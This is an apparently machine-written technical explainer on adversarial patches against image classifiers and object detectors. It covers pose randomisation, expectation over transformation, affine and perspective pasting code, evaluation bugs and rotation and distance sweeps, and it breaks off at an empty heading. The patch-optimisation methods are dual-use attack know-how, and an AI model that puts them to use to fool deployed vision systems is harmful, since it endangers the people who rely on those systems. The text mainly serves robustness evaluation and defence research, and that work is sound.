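# Rotation, Scaling and Placement in Adversarial Patch Evaluation

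## What an adversarial patch is and why its pose matters

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image with pixels optimised to make a vision model err on any image that contains it. An attacker can paste the patch into an image file, or print it and place it in a camera's view. The patch's position, angle and size make up its pose. A patch that fools a model at one pose may have no effect at another, so a model's score in a patch test depends on which poses the tester chooses.

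Adversarial patches in this research usually target an image classifier, a model that takes in an image's pixels, assigns a probability to every class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that serves as a standard benchmark. The common version has 1,000 classes, including toasters and bananas, and contains 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), a paper on generating patches. Patches also work against object detectors, models that draw a box around each object they find and name what is in it.

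### How a patch differs from a faint perturbation

The older attack on classifiers changes every pixel a little. Starting from an image x, the attacker searches for an image x′ that the model gets wrong, keeping the difference between the two below a small bound. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) shows one such perturbation in which no pixel changes by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch leaves most pixels untouched and overwrites the rest with any values that help the attack, so people can see it. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) calls attacks that change the whole image slightly "fully-affecting" and those that cover part of it "partially-affecting". A perturbation with the same dimensions as the image fits in only one way, but testing a patch requires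 choosing where to put it.

An attack is *targeted* if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "toaster" for every picture, and *untargeted* if any wrong answer will do. A success rate means little unless the evaluator defines success, because the same patches can score quite differently under different definitions. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made patches for 14 target classes and put each one in the bottom right corner of 100 ImageNet images not used in the optimisation. With pixel values inside the normal range, the classifier ranked the target class first in 74.1% of attempts and no longer ranked the original class first in 78.9%. When success also required the target class to get a probability of at least 90%, the targeted rate fell to 28.3%.

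Attackers can tailor a patch to a single image or make one *universal* patch to use on any image. Rao and colleagues compute a new patch for every test image because they want to train defences against the stronger attack. A sticker on a table has to be universal, since its maker cannot know what picture the camera will take. Tailored patches are also brittle. In an earlier experiment, Karmon and colleagues optimised squares of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image's area, each for one image and one location. They allowed pixel values outside the normal range. Shifting a square by a single pixel restored the original class with high confidence.

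### The first universal patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, avoided that brittleness by randomising the patch's pose during optimisation. At each step, they pasted the patch into random ImageNet photographs, with a random position, rotation and size in each, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to make the target class more probable. In their released code, the rotation stays within 22.5° either way and the patch's width ranges from a tenth of the image's side to the full side. The workshop version of the paper describes these operations as a family of affine transformations, which can rotate, resize, shear and shift a picture but keep parallel lines parallel.

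In the best-known result, the ImageNet classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. Placing the printed sticker beside them changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This photograph shows only one arrangement on one table, and the paper's systematic evidence comes from a digital experiment on patch size.

For that experiment Brown and colleagues used five classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They optimised some patches for a single model and tested them on it. They optimised another on all five at once and averaged its success over the five. Both are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights. For a black-box attack, they optimised a patch on four of the models and tested it on the fifth. The control patch was an ordinary photograph of a toaster. At each size, they pasted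 the patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the classifier predicted the target class.

Brown and colleagues published the result as a plot, and two later papers took similar numbers from it. In *LaVAN*, Karmon and colleagues report that a white-box patch has to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions. Żołna and colleagues give a minimum of 10% of the pixels for 90% success. Brown and colleagues also made patches disguised as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and according to *LaVAN*, a disguised patch needs about 35% of the image for a similar result. Each point on the plot comes from 400 images, so chance alone can move a success rate near 90% by about three percentage points either way.

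The toaster photograph did poorly, so most of the effect comes from the optimised pattern and not from having a toaster in the picture. In the output saved with the released code, at half the image's side length, the photograph succeeded on one of 16 images against Inception-v3, while a patch optimised for Xception succeeded on 15 of 16 against Xception. This comparison is only illustrative because it uses 16 images and two different models.

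The percentages on the plot are fractions of the image's area, which is easy to miss because the axis is labelled "% of image size". This is clear from the code, which gives a round patch covering a fraction a of the image a diameter of 2√(a/π) times the image's side. A patch with 10% of the area is therefore a disc about 36% of the side across. Someone who read the 10% as a width would test a disc covering 0.8% of the image, roughly a thirteenth of the intended area, and would probably conclude that the attack does not work.

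It is less clear why a patch works. Brown and colleagues think that a classifier, which must give one label to a picture of several things, learns to pick out the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubt this. They computed which pixels would have to change to restore the original label, and much of the change, in some examples nearly all of it, fell outside the patch.

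### Optimising for an average

The random sampling comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who named the method *expectation over transformation*, or EOT. Applied to a patch, the objective is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\left[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, t)\big)\right]$$

Here x is a photograph from a collection X, and t is a transformation, drawn from a distribution T, that sets the patch's position, rotation and size. A(p, x, t) is the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in, and ŷ is the target class. The objective is to find the patch p that maximises the average log-probability of the target class over photographs and poses. Brown and colleagues write the location as a separate variable, and *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), a recent paper on a defence, still states the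 objective in that form.

An attacker does not know the pose in advance, so a patch that works at only one pose is of little use. Success at every pose is unattainable because someone can always place the camera so far away that the patch shrinks to nothing, as Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*. Average success over plausible poses is a more suitable goal because an attacker can improve it.

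At each step, the optimiser estimates the gradient of the full average by drawing a few photographs and poses and averaging their gradients. This requires only that the transformation be differentiable, as rotation, resizing and shifting are. Taking the logarithm of the target class's probability makes bad failures count heavily. A pose that gives the target class a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1 to the sum, while one that gives it 0.01 adds about −4.6.

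Athalye and colleagues first tested the idea on faint perturbations. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images, each towards a random target class, and then applied 1,000 new random transformations to each result. These combined rotation within 22.5°, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, and small changes of brightness and noise. On average, the classifier assigned the target class to 96.4% of the transformed versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface, which a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. A baseball optimised to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs.

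The 96.4% holds for transformations drawn from the distribution used in the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee outside that distribution. A wider distribution also generally requires a larger perturbation, which may partly explain why the universal patches in *LaVAN* worked at 2% of the image while Brown's needed 10%. *LaVAN* varied the patches' position during optimisation but not their rotation or size, and its test across images placed them in a single corner.

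A high average success rate can also hide angles at which the patch always fails. A patch that succeeds 90% of the time over a range of angles might work nine times out of ten at every angle, or it might work every time in nine tenths of the range and never in the rest.

### A fixed pattern and a moving camera

Once an attacker puts a patch on a wall, its pattern is fixed. The attacker chooses the wall but, as Fendley and colleagues note, has no control over the pose of the system that will view the patch. For example, as a car approaches a sign, any patch on the sign grows in the image and its angle changes from frame to frame.

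Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, base their evaluation on a patch's *operational envelope*, the set of viewing conditions, such as distance and camera angle, under which the attack succeeds. A test at a single pose cannot distinguish a patch that works from one carefully chosen view, which may pose little practical risk, from a patch that works from most of the views a camera would naturally have, which is a serious threat. In their experiments, patches worked at the view they were made for, but success often fell sharply outside a narrow envelope.

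Camera distance alone can change how effective a patch appears. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's average precision (higher means better detection) rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from 0 to 9 metres away from a printed patch. A test only at nine metres would have missed most of the harm. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes much physical testing as unsystematic, with success rates over video frames that do not allow a fair comparison between patches. If one team films from closer than another, its patch can look stronger simply because of the difference in distance.

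Defences have the same weakness. Rao and colleagues trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images, on pictures carrying 8-by-8-pixel patches. One classifier was trained with patches at a fixed location and another with patches at random locations. When tested against new patches at random locations, each optimised for 100 steps, the fixed-location classifier got 43.3% of test images wrong and the random-location classifier got 18.1% wrong. Optimising the patches for 1,000 steps raised the error rates to 73.9% and 57.2%, removing much of the benefit of training with varied locations.

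A larger patch can also defeat a defence. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Feature Norm Clip, a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside a detector, by pasting patches onto photographs of people. At the customary size, with the patch's side at one fifth of the diagonal of the box around the person, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53% against every patch tried, compared with 37.3% without the defence. At one and a half times that side length, the defence gave no significant benefit against a patch optimised to beat it, though average precision stayed above 60% against patches made without the defence in mind. Defeating the defence took a patch that was both larger and optimised against it, so an evaluation at the customary size would have missed the weakness.

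*Filtered-ViT* reports that its defence has a robust accuracy (accuracy on images that carry patches) of 46.3% on ImageNet with four patches, each covering 1% of the image. Khanal and colleagues put the patches in the four corners, reasoning that attackers may prefer unobtrusive places. That choice is defensible, but the 46.3% applies only to patches in the corners, so a patch in the middle of the image would need its own test.

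### Making the patch and testing it

Transformations enter an evaluation in two places. The *optimisation range* is the set of transformations that the attacker samples while making the patch, and it shapes the pattern. The *test range* is the set that the evaluator samples afterwards, when the pattern can no longer change. The quantities differ too. Optimisation averages log-probabilities, while a targeted test usually counts hits:

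$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of test cases in which the model predicts } \hat{y}}{\text{number of test cases}}$$

where each test case is one photograph with the finished patch at one pose from the test range.

The two ranges often coincide without comment. Brown and colleagues' released code uses the same function to pick random poses for optimisation and testing. Their size experiment fixes the patch size at each point of the plot but keeps the rotation within the same 22.5°, so the 90% success at 10% of the image area applies to nearly upright patches. The paper ends with a printable sticker and advises keeping it within 20° of vertical.

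Fendley and colleagues deliberately made the two ranges differ to measure the effect of the mismatch. They optimised patches for 100 target classes over a restricted range of rotations or sizes, then tested each patch on 512 images over the full range. They found that the mismatch can make patches much less effective, and that size matters most.

Current work still optimises over fairly narrow rotations. *Vision Transformers* (2025), which studies patches against a newer type of classifier, samples rotations within 20° and sizes from 25% to 125% of the original. Testing within the same 20° would show how well the optimisation worked, while testing at all angles would also show how the patch performs outside that range, such as when it is hung sideways. Both tests are useful, but a low score on the wider one could mean either that the model resists patches at those angles or that the attacker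 never optimised for them. To find out which, the evaluator has to optimise a new patch over the wider range and test again.

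## How a patch is transformed and pasted into an image

A sampled pose consists of an angle, a size and a shift. Before the classifier makes a prediction, software builds a matrix from these numbers, works out which part of the patch falls on each image pixel, and interpolates a colour there. It applies the same transformation to a mask that marks the patch's outline, then blends the patch into the photograph. Mistakes in this procedure rarely crash the program, and more often make the success rate too low or too high without anyone noticing.

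For example, a 50×50-pixel patch in a 224×224-pixel image might be rotated by 22.5° and shifted 68 pixels to the right of centre. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, uses these sizes, with rotations and shifts no larger than these.

### From a pose to a matrix

Measure positions on the patch from its centre and positions in the image from the image's top-left corner, with x running right and y running down. Scaling the patch by s, rotating it by α and moving its centre to (t_x, t_y) sends the patch point (x, y) to the image point (x′, y′):

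$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = s\begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} t_x \\ t_y \end{pmatrix}$$

*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) combines rotation, scaling and shift in a single 3×3 matrix and uses it to paste a patch that one drone carries into the camera view of another. The extra row and column allow the shift to be applied in the same multiplication as the rotation and scaling. Because the image's y-axis points down, a positive angle turns the patch clockwise on the screen.

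In the example, s is 1, α is 22.5° and the patch's centre goes to (180, 112). The corners land here:

| Corner of the patch | Position on the patch | Position in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | (−25, −25) | (166.5, 79.3) |
| Top right | (25, −25) | (212.7, 98.5) |
| Bottom right | (25, 25) | (193.5, 144.7) |
| Bottom left | (−25, 25) | (147.3, 125.5) |

A rotated square takes up more width than an upright one. If its side is a, it reaches this far from its centre, both horizontally and vertically:

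$$\text{half-extent} = \frac{a}{2}\left(|\cos\alpha| + |\sin\alpha|\right)$$

In the example, the rotated patch's half-extent is 25 × 1.307 = 32.7 pixels. The patch's centre is 44 pixels from the right edge of the image, so 11.3 pixels remain free, compared with 19 for an upright patch. The worst case is 45°, where the half-extent is 35.4 pixels and 8.6 pixels remain free. A 50-pixel patch shifted by 68 pixels therefore stays inside the image at every angle. A 71-pixel patch with the same shift, rotated by 22.5°, would cross the edge by about two pixels.

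The matrix scales and rotates the patch about its own centre and shifts it last, so scaling and rotation don't affect where the patch's centre lands. Brown and colleagues define their patch operator in the same order. Suppose a program instead shifts the patch 68 pixels to the right of the image's centre and then rotates it about that centre. The patch ends up 62.8 pixels to the right of centre and 26.0 pixels below it, about 27 pixels from its intended position. Scaling by half after the shift would also halve the shift, to 34 pixels. Scaling and rotation can be done in either order as long as the scaling is the same in both directions.

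The code that Brown and colleagues released can place part of a patch outside the image. The library function it uses rotates an image about its top-left corner, and the code adds a shift to compensate. The code also shifts the patch to a random position, but it applies this shift in the patch's own coordinates, so the shift rotates along with the patch. The code limits the random shift to the free space around an upright patch, and a rotated shift can exceed that limit. With rotations spread evenly over 22.5° either way, this happens in about 8% of random placements. A round patch with 10% of the area of a 299-by-299-pixel image is 107 pixels wide and can lose up to 29 pixels of that width. The loss is usually much smaller, so it probably has little effect on the published success rates.

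Conventions also differ between libraries. In PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, the *affine* function rotates clockwise, keeps the image's centre fixed and shifts the image after rotating it. An evaluator who moves a test to another library has to check the direction of rotation, the fixed point and the order of operations.

### Reading colours from the patch

It might seem natural to send each patch pixel to its place in the image. But this leaves gaps, because after a rotation or an enlargement some image pixels receive no patch pixel at all. The method in *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) avoids the gaps by going backwards: for every output pixel, it finds the matching point in the source. Patch code does the same, using the inverse of the matrix:

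$$x = \frac{\cos\alpha\,(x'-t_x) + \sin\alpha\,(y'-t_y)}{s}, \qquad y = \frac{-\sin\alpha\,(x'-t_x) + \cos\alpha\,(y'-t_y)}{s}$$

A programmer who confuses the matrix with its inverse gets a patch that turns the wrong way and grows when it should shrink.

The matching point usually falls between patch pixels, so the software has to interpolate. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, described a method that later patch papers build on, though they designed it for networks that learn to crop and straighten their own input. With bilinear interpolation, the colour V at a sampling point (x, y) is

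$$V = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} U_{nm}\,\max(0, 1-|x-m|)\,\max(0, 1-|y-n|)$$

where U_nm is the colour of the source pixel in row n and column m. The weights are zero for every pixel except the four nearest.

In the example, the image pixel centred at (190.5, 120.5) maps to a point 12.95 pixels to the right of the patch's centre and 3.83 pixels below it. The four patch pixels around that point get weights of about 0.36, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15, and the image pixel takes the weighted average of their colours.

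Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel instead, which makes rotated edges jagged. It is the default in PyTorch's *RandomAffine*, while *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample* uses bilinear interpolation by default. Two evaluators using PyTorch can therefore test the same patch at the same pose and give the classifier slightly different pixels. A third option, bicubic interpolation, can produce values outside the range of its input, including negative ones. Without the clamping that PyTorch recommends, the patch can contain colours that no image file can store.

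### The mask and the blend

The mask is an array with ones where the patch should go and zeros elsewhere. The software transforms it with the same matrix as the patch and then combines the two with the photograph, pixel by pixel:

$$x' = (1 - \text{mask})\cdot x + \text{mask}\cdot\text{patch}$$

In this formula, x is the photograph and x′ is the finished test image. The patch replaces the photograph where the mask is 1, and the photograph stays unchanged where the mask is 0. Interpolation produces mask values between 0 and 1 along the patch's edges, so the two images blend there.

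The patch and its mask must have the same pose. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023), which searches for good places to put a fixed pattern, applies one affine transformation to both. A simple way to guarantee a shared pose is to attach the mask to the patch as a fourth channel, after red, green and blue, and transform all four together. Separate calls to a random transformation would give the patch and mask different poses.

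If a patch has soft edges and its array contains zeros around the pattern, interpolation mixes those zeros into the colours at the pattern's edge, and multiplying by the mask then darkens the edge a second time. Where the patch covers half of a pixel, its colour gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half. Extending the pattern's edge colours into the surrounding area prevents this.

The code also has to transform the mask before subtracting it from 1. The workshop paper by Brown and colleagues gives the formula as t(m⊙z) + t(1 − m)⊙x, which inverts the mask before transforming it. Here z is the patch, m is the mask, x is the photograph, t is the transformation and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If code follows this order and the transformation fills empty areas with zeros, shrinking an image-sized mask to half its width leaves zeros over the outer three quarters of the image, and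 multiplying by them blacks out the photograph there. This would make the attack look much stronger, because most of the original scene would be missing. The released code avoids the problem by transforming the mask first and then inverting it.

### How gradients reach the patch

To improve a patch, the optimiser must compute how a small change in each patch pixel would change the classifier's output. It does this by propagating the gradient at the classifier's input back through the pasting steps.

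The blend multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only image pixels under the patch contribute to the patch's gradient. Interpolation then divides each image pixel's gradient among patch pixels in proportion to their weights. For the image pixel in the example, about 36% of the gradient goes to one patch pixel, 30% to another, and the rest to the remaining two. Each patch pixel's total is the sum of the gradients from every image pixel it helped to colour. The matrix stays constant during the step, so expectation over transformation needs no gradient for the pose.

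An attacker who also wants to optimise the pose needs a gradient for the sampling coordinates. Jaderberg and colleagues derive one for bilinear interpolation from the differences between neighbouring source pixels, which show how the colour would change if the sampling point moved slightly. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, this gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny movement usually doesn't change which pixel is closest. An attacker using nearest-neighbour interpolation can therefore use gradients to optimise the patch's pattern but not its pose.

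Hanfeld and colleagues used both gradients. They wrote the pasting step as a differentiable function, place(C, P, T), of the camera image C, the patch P and the matrix T. They attacked a drone that follows a person, aiming to make it mispredict the person's position. They kept the rotation at zero because a standard drone cannot hold a tilt, and optimised the scale and shift. They compared three ways of optimising the patch and its pose. The first updated both together. The second alternated between them and also tried random new poses. The third, a hybrid, updated both together and then refined the poses with random restarts. On images not used in the optimisation, the hybrid's average error (the distance between the drone's prediction and the attacker's target) was 42% lower than with joint updates alone and 4% lower than with alternation. The restarts took about 30 times as much computing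 time.

Hanfeld and colleagues introduced the restarts because gradient steps can get stuck at a pose that is only locally best. Bilinear interpolation probably contributes to this. In *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) note that its coordinate gradient depends only on immediately neighbouring pixels and so may not reflect the effect of a larger movement. An evaluation that searches for the worst pose by gradients alone may miss it and overstate the model's robustness.

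An optimisation run can also be difficult to repeat exactly. According to PyTorch, the backward pass of its sampling function can be nondeterministic on Nvidia graphics cards, so two runs with the same random seed may produce slightly different patches. Evaluators should therefore save and share the finished patch as well as the code.

### What a stated size means

The 50-pixel patch covers 2,500 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 4.98% of the area, but its side is 22.3% as long as the image's. Papers use both measures of patch size. A square patch that covers 10% of the area has a side √0.1, or 31.6%, as long as the image's. Fendley and colleagues measure patch size relative to the image's edge, so their 30% patch covers 9% of the area and is nearly the same size as the 10% patch on Brown's plot.

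The software toolkit attribench has a misleadingly named setting, "patch size percent", which takes a fraction of the image's area, not a percentage. The toolkit multiplies this value by the number of pixels in the image and takes the square root to get the patch's side. Entering 0.1 gives a 70-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. Someone who entered 10 to mean 10 percent would get a patch 708 pixels wide.

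Other papers size the patch relative to an object, as Zhang and colleagues did with the box around a person. They usually made the patch's width a fifth of the box's diagonal, so a box of 60 by 160 pixels gets a patch 34 pixels wide, which covers 2.3% of a 224-pixel square image. If the person stands three times as far away, the patch's width is still a fifth of the diagonal, but the patch covers about 0.26% of the image. This is realistic for a patch on clothing, but it means that a single stated size corresponds to a wide range of sizes in the image.

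A scale can also be relative to the patch's stored size. The instructions for *ImageNet-Patch* describe the scale setting as relative to "image dimensions", but the stored arrays are as large as the image, with the 50-pixel patch inside. Scaling such an array by 0.5 therefore gives a 25-pixel patch, not one half as wide as the image.

Under these four conventions, a size of 0.3 gives very different square patches in a 224-pixel image:

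| What 0.3 is a fraction of | Where this convention appears | Width of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Image area | Brown and colleagues, attribench | 123 pixels |
| Image side | Fendley and colleagues | 67 pixels |
| Diagonal of the object's box | Zhang and colleagues | 51 pixels, for a 60×160 box |
| Width of the stored patch | *ImageNet-Patch* | 15 pixels, for a 50-pixel patch |

Even a patch size in pixels is incomplete without the model's input size. A 50-pixel patch covers 4.98% of a 224-pixel image but only 2.8% of a 299-pixel one, and Brown's released code uses both input sizes. It is safest to report the widths of both the patch and the image, in pixels, at the model's input.

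### What an affine map cannot express

An affine map can only turn a square patch into a parallelogram, but a camera that views the patch at an angle records edges that converge towards the far side. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, model this by placing the patch in three dimensions. A point with horizontal position X, vertical position Y and depth Z appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the camera's focal length. Dividing by depth makes the nearer parts of the patch look larger.

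For a flat patch, the result is a homography. *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor* (2024) writes out the formula, which has the form

$$x' = \frac{a_1 x + a_2 y + a_3}{c_1 x + c_2 y + c_3}, \qquad y' = \frac{b_1 x + b_2 y + b_3}{c_1 x + c_2 y + c_3}$$

If c₁ and c₂ are zero, the denominator is constant and the map is affine. A general affine map has six parameters: four for scale, angle and shift, and two for shear and separate scaling in the two directions. A homography has eight, because its matrix has nine entries but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves the map unchanged. Three pairs of matching points determine an affine map, while a homography needs four, which can be the corners of a square patch and their positions in the image.

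The difference between an affine and a perspective map matters more when the patch is turned sharply or the camera is close. Suppose the 50-pixel patch is at the centre of a 224-pixel image from a camera with a 60° field of view, the field of view that Lennon and colleagues simulate. If the patch turns 60° about its vertical axis, it becomes about 25 pixels wide, with a near edge 56 pixels tall and a far edge 45 pixels tall. An affine map can reproduce the narrowing, but it must keep the two edges equally tall. At 20° the edges are 52 and 48 pixels tall, and an affine map comes close. The two heights differ even less when the patch is smaller or more distant, which may help explain why *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, found only a modest gap in corner error, 1.35 for affine rendering and 1.13 for perspective rendering.

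Newer attacks often use the homography from the start. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, uses a homography to map a patch lying on a table into the camera image. *AdvDyn* (2026), an attack on infrared person detectors, finds a person's shoulders and hips with pose-estimation software and fits the patch's four corners to these points. The patch follows the person's size and posture, so the evaluator doesn't choose its size directly. This method treats the torso as flat, and neither an affine map nor a homography can represent folds in a shirt.

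Switching to a homography changes only how the software computes the sampling points. Interpolation, masking, blending and gradient computation work as before.

### Faults and checks

An evaluator can find most geometric errors by painting the four corners of a test patch in different colours and comparing where they land with calculated positions, such as those in the table of corners above. This check catches rotation about the wrong point or in the wrong direction, as well as swapped axes. Image arrays list rows before columns, so the vertical position comes first. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the robustness-testing library secml-torch, the bounds named x select rows, so a reader who took them as horizontal positions would expect the patch in the wrong place.

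An identity test, with no rotation, scaling or shift, should return the patch unchanged. If its outermost pixels come back darker, the likely cause is a mismatch between PyTorch's two sampling functions. *torch.nn.functional.affine_grid* produces the sampling points, and the other function reads the colours at those points. Both have an option that sets whether the image ends at the centres of its outermost pixels or at their outer edges. If the settings differ, the sampling points at the border are off by half a pixel, and the border mixes with the zeros outside. Half a pixel is unlikely to matter for a patch optimised over many positions, but it might for patches like the single-image ones of Karmon and colleagues, which stopped working after a shift of one pixel.

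Black corners around a rotated patch mean that the program rotated the pattern but not the mask. Rotating a 50×50 pattern by 22.5° inside a 50×50 array cuts off the pattern's corners, about 13% of its area, and leaves four empty triangles totalling about 330 of the array's 2,500 pixels. An upright mask then pastes these triangles into the photograph. Placing the pattern in an array at least 71 pixels wide before rotating it leaves room for every angle. Brown's code stores pixel values from −1 to 1, so empty pixels, which are zero, would be medium grey rather than black and easier to overlook.

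A good test for masking errors is to paste a plain white patch onto a plain white image. The result should be white everywhere, whatever the patch's pose. Black or grey corners suggest that the program did not transform the mask, a dark outline suggests that it weighted the edges twice, and a black background suggests that it inverted the mask too early.

Aliasing appears when a program shrinks a patch without averaging its pixels first. If the patch shrinks to a tenth of its width, as the smallest patches in Brown's code do, each image pixel covers about 100 patch pixels, but bilinear interpolation reads only four of them. For example, a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide might be shrunk to a third of its width. A camera would record an almost even grey at that size, because each of its pixels averages the light from several squares. Bilinear interpolation can sample the centre of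 one square each time and return a checkerboard at full contrast. Moving the sampling points by half a pixel turns the result grey.

Aliasing shows up in an evaluation as a success rate that jumps when the patch's size or position changes by a fraction of a pixel. The evaluator can check for it by repeating the test with a patch resized by a function that averages pixels. If the score changes noticeably, the first test measured a pattern that a camera would not have recorded. Jaderberg and colleagues warned that shrinking with bilinear sampling can cause aliasing. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose taking eight extra samples around each point and fitting a linear approximation to them. A classifier using this method had an error rate of 4.85% without shrinking and 4.86% with fourfold shrinking.

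Another fault is pasting the patch before the model's own preprocessing. A common sequence for ImageNet resizes a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224×224 pixels. Under the instructions for *ImageNet-Patch*, the evaluator pastes the patch after both steps. If the evaluator pastes it into a 500×375 photograph before them, the 50-pixel patch shrinks to 34 pixels, and its share of the final image falls from 5% to 2.3%. The crop also removes about 86 pixels from each side of the original photograph, so a patch placed against the left or right edge disappears, and the evaluator records a failed attack on an image that contains no patch.

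Pasting the patch before resizing the image can be the right choice, because a camera photographs a real patch before any resizing. The evaluator then has to measure the patch's size and position again after preprocessing. Whichever order is used, the evaluator can check both by saving a few images exactly as they enter the model and measuring the patch in them.

Normalisation is the last step before the image enters the model. It subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation. For red in ImageNet images, these are 0.485 and 0.229, so the red value of a white pixel, which is 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, becomes 2.25. A second normalisation turns this into 7.7, far outside the range of the model's training inputs. Double normalisation often happens because the data loader normalises the images and the model then does so again. If it affects whole images, accuracy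 on unpatched photographs drops below its published value, so comparing the two is a useful first check.

If the fault affects only the patch, accuracy on unpatched images stays normal. A patch normalised twice has impossible colours and may seem more effective than it is. The opposite mistake, pasting an unnormalised patch into a normalised photograph, limits its red values to between 0.485 and 0.714 on the usual scale, so the patch looks washed out and will probably fail. To find either fault, the evaluator reverses the normalisation at the model's input and checks that every patch pixel lies between 0 and 1. The public attack script *place attack* restricts the pasted image to values from −3 to 3, which suggests that it works with normalised pixels. For red, these limits correspond to −0.20 and 1.17, so they allow colours that neither a screen nor a printer can produce.

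Cropping at the border is harder to spot because the test image still looks plausible with part of the patch outside it. Attacks then succeed less often near the edges, and the evaluator may conclude that the model resists patches there when the patches were just cropped. Adding up the values of the transformed mask reveals the cropping. For the 50-pixel patch at its original scale, the sum should be close to 2,500 at every angle and position, and a much lower sum means that part of the patch is missing.

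The evaluator can prevent cropping by using the half-extent formula to limit the shift. In a 224-pixel image, the 50-pixel patch rotated by 22.5° can move up to 79 pixels from the centre in each direction. Larger patches have a smaller limit and stay closer to the centre, so a comparison of patch sizes is partly confounded by position. Using the largest patch's limit for all sizes avoids this, but small patches are then never tested near the border.

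## How success changes with rotation, size and distance

A one-factor sweep measures how a single pose parameter, such as rotation, size or distance, affects a patch's success rate. The evaluator holds the other parameters constant or randomises them, and optimises a patch over a limited range of the chosen parameter. The evaluator then tests the patch over the parameter's full range and plots success rate against the parameter. Repeating the test with a patch optimised over a wider range gives a second curve, and comparing the two shows where the wider range raises or lowers the success rate.

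The two main sweeps on image classifiers, from 2020 and 2021, come from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Both attacked ResNet-50, now an old convolutional network, with full access to its weights, and randomised the patch's position while varying its other pose parameters.

Fendley and colleagues drew 100 target classes at random from the ImageNet list and tested each patch on 512 images, with a new random pose for each image. This gives one or two tests per degree of rotation for a single patch, and about 140 for all 100 patches together. Their curves are therefore reliable as averages over classes but show little about any one patch.

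Lennon and colleagues used fewer classes and tested each one more thoroughly. After preliminary runs, they chose 15 target classes: five that worked well as targets, five moderately and five badly. They optimised each patch on 200 batches of 32 images and tested it on 320 images at every pose. Their simulated camera also let them turn the patch away from the viewer and change its distance. They gave distances in metres, but the unit is arbitrary.

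To summarise a whole curve in one number, Lennon and colleagues introduced *mean Attack Success over Transformations*, or mAST:

$$\text{mAST}_{\phi} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{\beta} S_c(\phi)\,d\phi$$

Here φ is the parameter being varied, α and β are the ends of the test range, C is the set of target classes, and S_c(φ) is the success rate at φ of the patch made for class c. The integral divided by β − α is one patch's average success rate over the range. With evenly spaced test poses, it is close to the plain mean of the measured success rates. mAST averages this value over all classes, so it runs from 0 to 1.

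Lennon and colleagues computed it separately for each tier:

| Parameter varied | Optimisation range | Top five classes | Middle five | Bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| | ±45° | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| | ±90° | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Yaw | 0° only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| | ±20° | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| | ±40° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
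| | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Distance | 7 m only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| | 6–8 m | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| | 5–9 m | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| | 4–10 m | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Scores are comparable only within the same parameter, because the roll average covers a full turn, the yaw average 180° and the distance average 10 metres. Converting a score into a range can make it easier to interpret. A patch would get a roll score of 0.08 if it always worked within about 14° of upright and never elsewhere. A yaw score of 0.34 corresponds to about 31° either way.

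### Size and distance

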